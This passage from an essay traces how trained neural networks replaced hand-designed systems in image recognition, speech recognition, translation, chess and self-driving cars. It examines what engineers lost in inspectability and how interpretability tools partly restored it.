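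By then the main rivals of neural networks were other learning methods, especially support vector machines, which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Their error is convex, shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps going downhill reaches the best answer. A network's error can have many dips, and gradient descent may stop in a poor one. When a network performs badly, an engineer therefore can't rule out that the search settled in the wrong place, as they could with a support vector machine.

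Researchers who took part in the revival told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers had rejected their papers on this ground for years. These are recollections from only three interviews, all with the winning side, but the published arguments are consistent with them. In a 2007 talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", Yann LeCun, one of the leaders of the revival, argued that when a method works in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee, the theory is at fault.

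Intelligibility came up in these disputes. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that the newer methods predicted better and were harder to understand. According to Cardon and colleagues, the connectionists persuaded others that handling large, messy datasets was worth giving up intelligibility and guarantees. Goel, a doctoral student in AI in 1986, recalls that demands for ways to explain neural networks came mostly from the symbolic camp then, as they do now. He suspects that this is partly because such demands support the case for explicit knowledge.

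After a large network won an image-recognition contest in 2012, somebody asked LeCun whether it was fundamentally different from his models of the 1980s. One witness recalls that he said they were exactly the same. The data and the computers had changed. In 2009, researchers had shown that graphics chips could train a network up to 70 times faster.

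## Tasks in which trained networks replaced explicit designs

In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, beating systems built on hand-designed features. Neural networks later replaced explicit designs in speech recognition, translation, chess and much of driving. Each time, engineers lost a way of inspecting the system, though the loss was sometimes smaller than it seems.

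### Image recognition

Many leading systems before 2012 described photographs with SIFT, a method that David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT divides a small patch of the picture into 16 squares and measures edge strength in eight directions in each, which gives 128 numbers. Lowe designed it so that these numbers would change little when the picture was enlarged, rotated or lit differently. A trained classifier then used the numbers from many patches to decide what the picture showed.

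Systems in the contest had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The winning network, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best system with hand-designed features. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun recalls that similar networks caught on in 2013 and were in wide use within months.

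Engineers knew what each SIFT number measured, but not why a certain combination of thousands of them made the classifier output "cat". So when trained networks replaced this design, engineers lost only their understanding of the first stage, since they had never been able to explain the final classification.

Researchers developed new tools to examine the networks. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Andrea Vedaldi's group at Oxford reconstructed images from a network's internal activity. In 2014 Jeff Clune's team found abstract patterns that networks confidently mislabelled, such as black and yellow stripes labelled as a school bus. Networks trained on different data mislabelled the same patterns. Some of the tools were also unreliable. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that explanations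 of a trained network and an untrained one can look identical.

### Speech recognition

Some speech recognisers of the 1970s relied on hand-written knowledge of sounds, words and grammar. Statistical systems replaced them. These choose the words $W$ that best account for the sound $A$:

$$\hat W = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, using a pronunciation dictionary. The second measures how likely people are to say those words. The probabilities came from data, but designers decided what each part did.

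If such a system wrote "wreck a nice beach" when somebody had said "recognise speech", an engineer could compare the two factors for both phrases. If the right phrase matched the sounds better, the fault was in the model of word sequences. If the system kept getting a surname wrong because it wasn't in the dictionary, somebody could add its pronunciation.

In speech recognition, neural networks at first replaced only the model of sounds. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues from four research groups reported that this change had cut the word error rate on a standard set of telephone calls from 23.6% to 16.1%, with the same training data. LeCun says that practically every speech recogniser on a phone used a network within eighteen months of the first such papers. In 2016 Microsoft reached an error rate of 5.9% on the same calls, about the same as professional transcribers.

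Later systems such as OpenAI's Whisper turn sound into text with a single network and have no dictionary that engineers could correct. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Engineers can't trace an invented sentence to one of two factors, but they can compare transcripts with human ones, cut out long silences (which seem to make invented text more likely), and supply likely names as hints.

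### Machine translation

Early commercial translation programs, such as Systran, used handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. Later, statistical programs learned tables of matching phrases from translated documents. Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network in 2016. In the company's own tests with human raters, the network made about 60% fewer errors on simple, isolated sentences. The gain looked smaller on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-French test, a single network scored 39.0 and a strong phrase-based system scored 37.0.

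With the networks, translators lost direct control over terminology. Suppose a boiler maker wants "relief valve" to be "soupape de sûreté" throughout a French manual. In a rule-based program, someone can change one dictionary entry. In a phrase-based program, they can add the pair to the phrase table or force its use. A network has no such entry, and may use the right term on one page and a synonym on the next.

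Developers have partly restored this control. They can force a network's output to include a required term, although the sentence around it may be ungrammatical. They can also train the network to copy terms marked in the source text, or give a language model a glossary in its prompt. A simple program can then check the translation for the required terms, even though people can't trace how the network produced them.

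Errors in meaning are harder to catch when a translation reads fluently. In 2017 Koehn and Knowles showed that neural translation systems used on unfamiliar kinds of text could produce fluent sentences that had little to do with the original. Phrase-based programs tended to produce clumsy text in the same situation, so readers could see that something was wrong.

### Chess

Chess offers the cleanest comparison, because for three years the program Stockfish had both an explicit evaluation and a neural network, and it used the same search procedure with each. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation scores the resulting positions.

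The explicit evaluation added up terms that experts had written, with one set of values for the middlegame and another for the endgame. A 2021 code change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), includes its trace for a sample position. These are the middlegame values in pawns, where a positive number favours White:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 |
| Mobility | +0.83 |
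| Passed pawns | −0.79 |
| Threats | −0.46 |
| King safety | −0.27 |
| Eight other terms together | +0.39 |
| Total | −1.03 |

A strong player who disagrees with the total can look for the term that seems wrong. If −0.27 understates the danger to White's king, the programmer can go straight to the code for king safety.

The network scored the same position at +1.54, so the two evaluations differed on who was ahead. The trace for the network splits its score into −0.57 for material and +2.12 for everything else, labelled "positional". It also estimates each piece's value by removing the piece and evaluating the position again. White's queen comes out at 12.4 pawns and Black's at 5.04. A programmer can see from this that White's queen matters a great deal here, but can't see why.

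Stockfish's developers added the network on 6 August 2020. It takes in little more than which piece is on which square. Its first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece, so after a typical move the program only has to subtract one set and add another, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 92.8 Elo points in 60,000 fast games and 89.5 in 40,000 slower ones. Elo points measure playing strength, and a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected score of

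$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so 92.8 points means scoring about 63% against the older version. By January 2024, according to a copy of the program's documentation in *SF wiki exploration*, the explicit evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network. At that distance the network scores 81%.

Stockfish's developers removed its explicit evaluation on 11 July 2023 (*Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux*, 2023). They did so because it made up about a quarter of the code but by then added only about 2 Elo points, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. One user, amchess, objected in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that its terms had matched the ideas in strategy books, so people could learn from it.

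Developers now rely on test games to judge changes to the network or the search. They play tens of thousands of games against the previous version and keep a change if the new version wins more. But they had tuned the explicit evaluation in the same way. Its king-safety term had a clear meaning, but its exact numbers were chosen because they won games, and an engineer would often have found no other design rationale for them.

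McGrath and colleagues used the old evaluation terms from Stockfish 8 (2016) to look for human concepts in AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself. They could read many of the concepts from its activity, though usually not perfectly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that researchers know what kind of reasoning to look for in a chess network because people have designed chess programs by hand.

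In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) diagnosed a fault in Leela Chess Zero, an open network similar to AlphaZero. They used the logit lens to read the network's preferred move at each layer, and found thousands of puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead.

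Sandmann and colleagues then calculated how the moves that each layer favoured would change Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counter these preferences, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously lost in this way.

This is a convincing diagnosis, because Sandmann and colleagues tested the suspected cause by changing it. It isn't yet a repair, because that percentage doesn't show how the change affected moves the network already got right. They used an evaluation from 2016 partly because nobody has written a newer readable one. That explicit design was too weak to keep in the program, but it was still good enough to help people understand the networks that replaced it.

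### Driving from 1991 to 2026

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the first networks to steer a vehicle on real roads. Earlier systems used hand-written code to find the road in a camera image. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*, ALVINN had 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs for different steering directions, which makes 4,950 connections. It could learn to drive on a road in under five minutes by watching a person drive.

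In 1991 the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American, he found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, argued that networks are "not just black boxes" and showed pictures of their weights. One hidden unit, for example, responded to a road on the left of the image and favoured a sharp left turn. The pictures explained a good deal, but even with only five hidden units, he had to experiment on the input to find a fault. Karvonen and colleagues' agent used much the same method to trace Gemma's error to the names "max" and "min". Pomerleau also used symbolic rules to choose between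 networks trained for different roads and to handle decisions such as where to turn.

For years afterwards, most companies built driving systems as a chain of modules for detecting objects, predicting how they would move, and planning a path. If the car braked for no reason, an engineer could check whether the detector had reported a pedestrian who wasn't there. End-to-end training adjusts the whole chain at once, from camera images to steering, so people may not be able to interpret the signals between the stages. According to Tesla, a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of its hand-written code for city driving in 2024.

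The companies make different claims about how they debug and validate their systems:

- Waymo, Google's sister company, runs taxis without drivers. Waymo (2026) warns that purely end-to-end systems risk "black box failures" and describes a separate safety system that monitors every path its main system proposes.
- Tesla says that its network can also output a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, the objects it has detected, or an explanation in words, and that engineers can use these for debugging.
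- Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, says that imitating human drivers doesn't distinguish common mistakes, such as rolling through a stop sign, from good driving. It combines networks with explicit safety rules.

Waymo and Tesla differ less than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo also trains its driving model end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms this but adds that the model also produces explicit objects and road maps, which allow checks while the car is driving. In a talk listed by AI Engineer (2025), a Waymo researcher showed a debugging view with cars, pedestrians and traffic lights marked.

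Such a view resembles a concept bottleneck that information can bypass. Waymo's components also exchange learned signals that have no names, so the view could show a pedestrian correctly while the planner relied on something else. The same could be true of Tesla's extra outputs. Waymo's separate monitor partly addresses this problem, because it can reject a dangerous path however it was produced. But Waymo describes the monitor as AI-based, so it may also have parts that people can't read.

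Mobileye's rules are easier to check. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua defined the shortest safe distance behind another car as

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, during which it may still accelerate at $a$. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car can't brake harder than $b_f$. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, $\rho$ is half a second, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres.

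Anyone can check this calculation, but its inputs come from a trained network. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres a second but the network's estimate is 20, the rule would approve a gap of 45 metres when the safe distance is 51.

The safety data can't show which design is better. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a driver. The insurer Swiss Re compared the first 25.3 million miles with its own claims data and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it was only partly independent. Tesla has published nothing comparable for driverless cars, and the two companies also use different sensors and maps and operate in different areas.

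Regulators' records show faults in both Tesla's and Waymo's systems. In October 2025 the US road safety agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, some at red lights. In the same period Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo updated its software to prevent this, but the school district reported further cases. The first repair failed even though Waymo's system marks objects and has a separate monitor.

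### Sutton, Brooks and Marcus

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from such replacements in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. When researchers build their own knowledge into a system, it helps at first, but progress then levels off and the system is overtaken by a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

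Language models have since strengthened Sutton's case, although he doubted in 2025 that they were a good example, because they depend so heavily on text written by people. His essay is also weaker evidence against readable systems than it may appear. Its chess example is Deep Blue, which won by massive search, so the method that outperformed explicit knowledge was itself explicit.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that successful networks still contain a lot of human design. For instance, people build convolution into image networks so that they treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right one. He also objected that relying on ever more computation was costly and that chips were no longer improving as they had.

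Vision transformers provided evidence against Brooks's argument in 2020, when they matched or beat convolutional networks with less built-in structure, given enough training data. Chess supports his argument better. When Stockfish's developers removed the explicit evaluation, they noted that it had never led to new inputs for the network. Yet Stockfish 18 gives its network inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns. Each version gained more than 40 Elo points, though other changes contributed. Designers have thus put chess knowledge back into the network's input, where its meaning is clear, but the layers after the input remain unreadable.

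In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for combining networks with symbols. He said that networks work well when rough answers will do, but fail on unusual cases. His best evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. He also showed that GPT-3 continued a story about a drink of cranberry and grape juice with "You are now dead."

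The article's title was a poor forecast, since language models improved greatly after 2022 by much the same methods. Marcus's proposal to build hybrids of networks and symbolic systems has been more successful. Some systems pair a network with Lean, a physics solver or a game search, and many language models now write and run code to do arithmetic. But networks have usually learned to use symbolic tools, whereas Marcus also wanted symbols inside the system's own reasoning.

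### Where explicit designs remain

Route planning still uses explicit search. Suppose a driver can go from A to D through B, which takes 5 + 4 minutes, or through C, which takes 6 + 5. The program labels each place with its shortest time from A: 0 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 9 for D. To check the result, it's enough to confirm that no road leads to a place sooner than its label. The road from C would reach D after 11 minutes, so 9 is the minimum. Services such as Google Maps now use networks to predict the times. If a prediction is wrong, the route with the shortest predicted time may be slow in practice.

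Constraint solvers schedule crews, build timetables and check chip designs. When no solution exists, some can produce a proof that another program can verify. Airbus has used the tool Astrée to prove that flight-control programs of more than 100,000 lines contain no errors of certain kinds, such as division by zero. The automatic trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro have run since 1998 on safety software that engineers developed together with its proof.

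In all these tasks, the inputs already have agreed meanings, such as a distance or a departure time, people can state exactly what counts as a correct answer, and the rules are few enough to write down. Tasks involving photographs, speech or ordinary language meet none of these conditions. Chess meets the first two, but networks still did better there because nobody could write down good enough rules for judging a position.

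### The comparison nobody has made

No theory-based system comes close to current language models across general tasks. MYCIN's rules were easier to read than a language model's weights, but MYCIN only advised on a few infections, while a language model can discuss infections, translate the advice and write software for the hospital. Part of the difference in readability may come from how much more a language model can do.

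Researchers have compared readable and unreadable designs of similar ability only on narrow tasks, such as predicting deaths from pneumonia. Between 2020 and 2023, a team could have gone further with Stockfish by giving its explicit evaluation more time per move to offset its 90-point Elo deficit, planting the same misjudgement in the explicit and neural versions, and measuring how long programmers took to find and repair it. No published study appears to have tried this, and language models have no explicit rival to compare them with.
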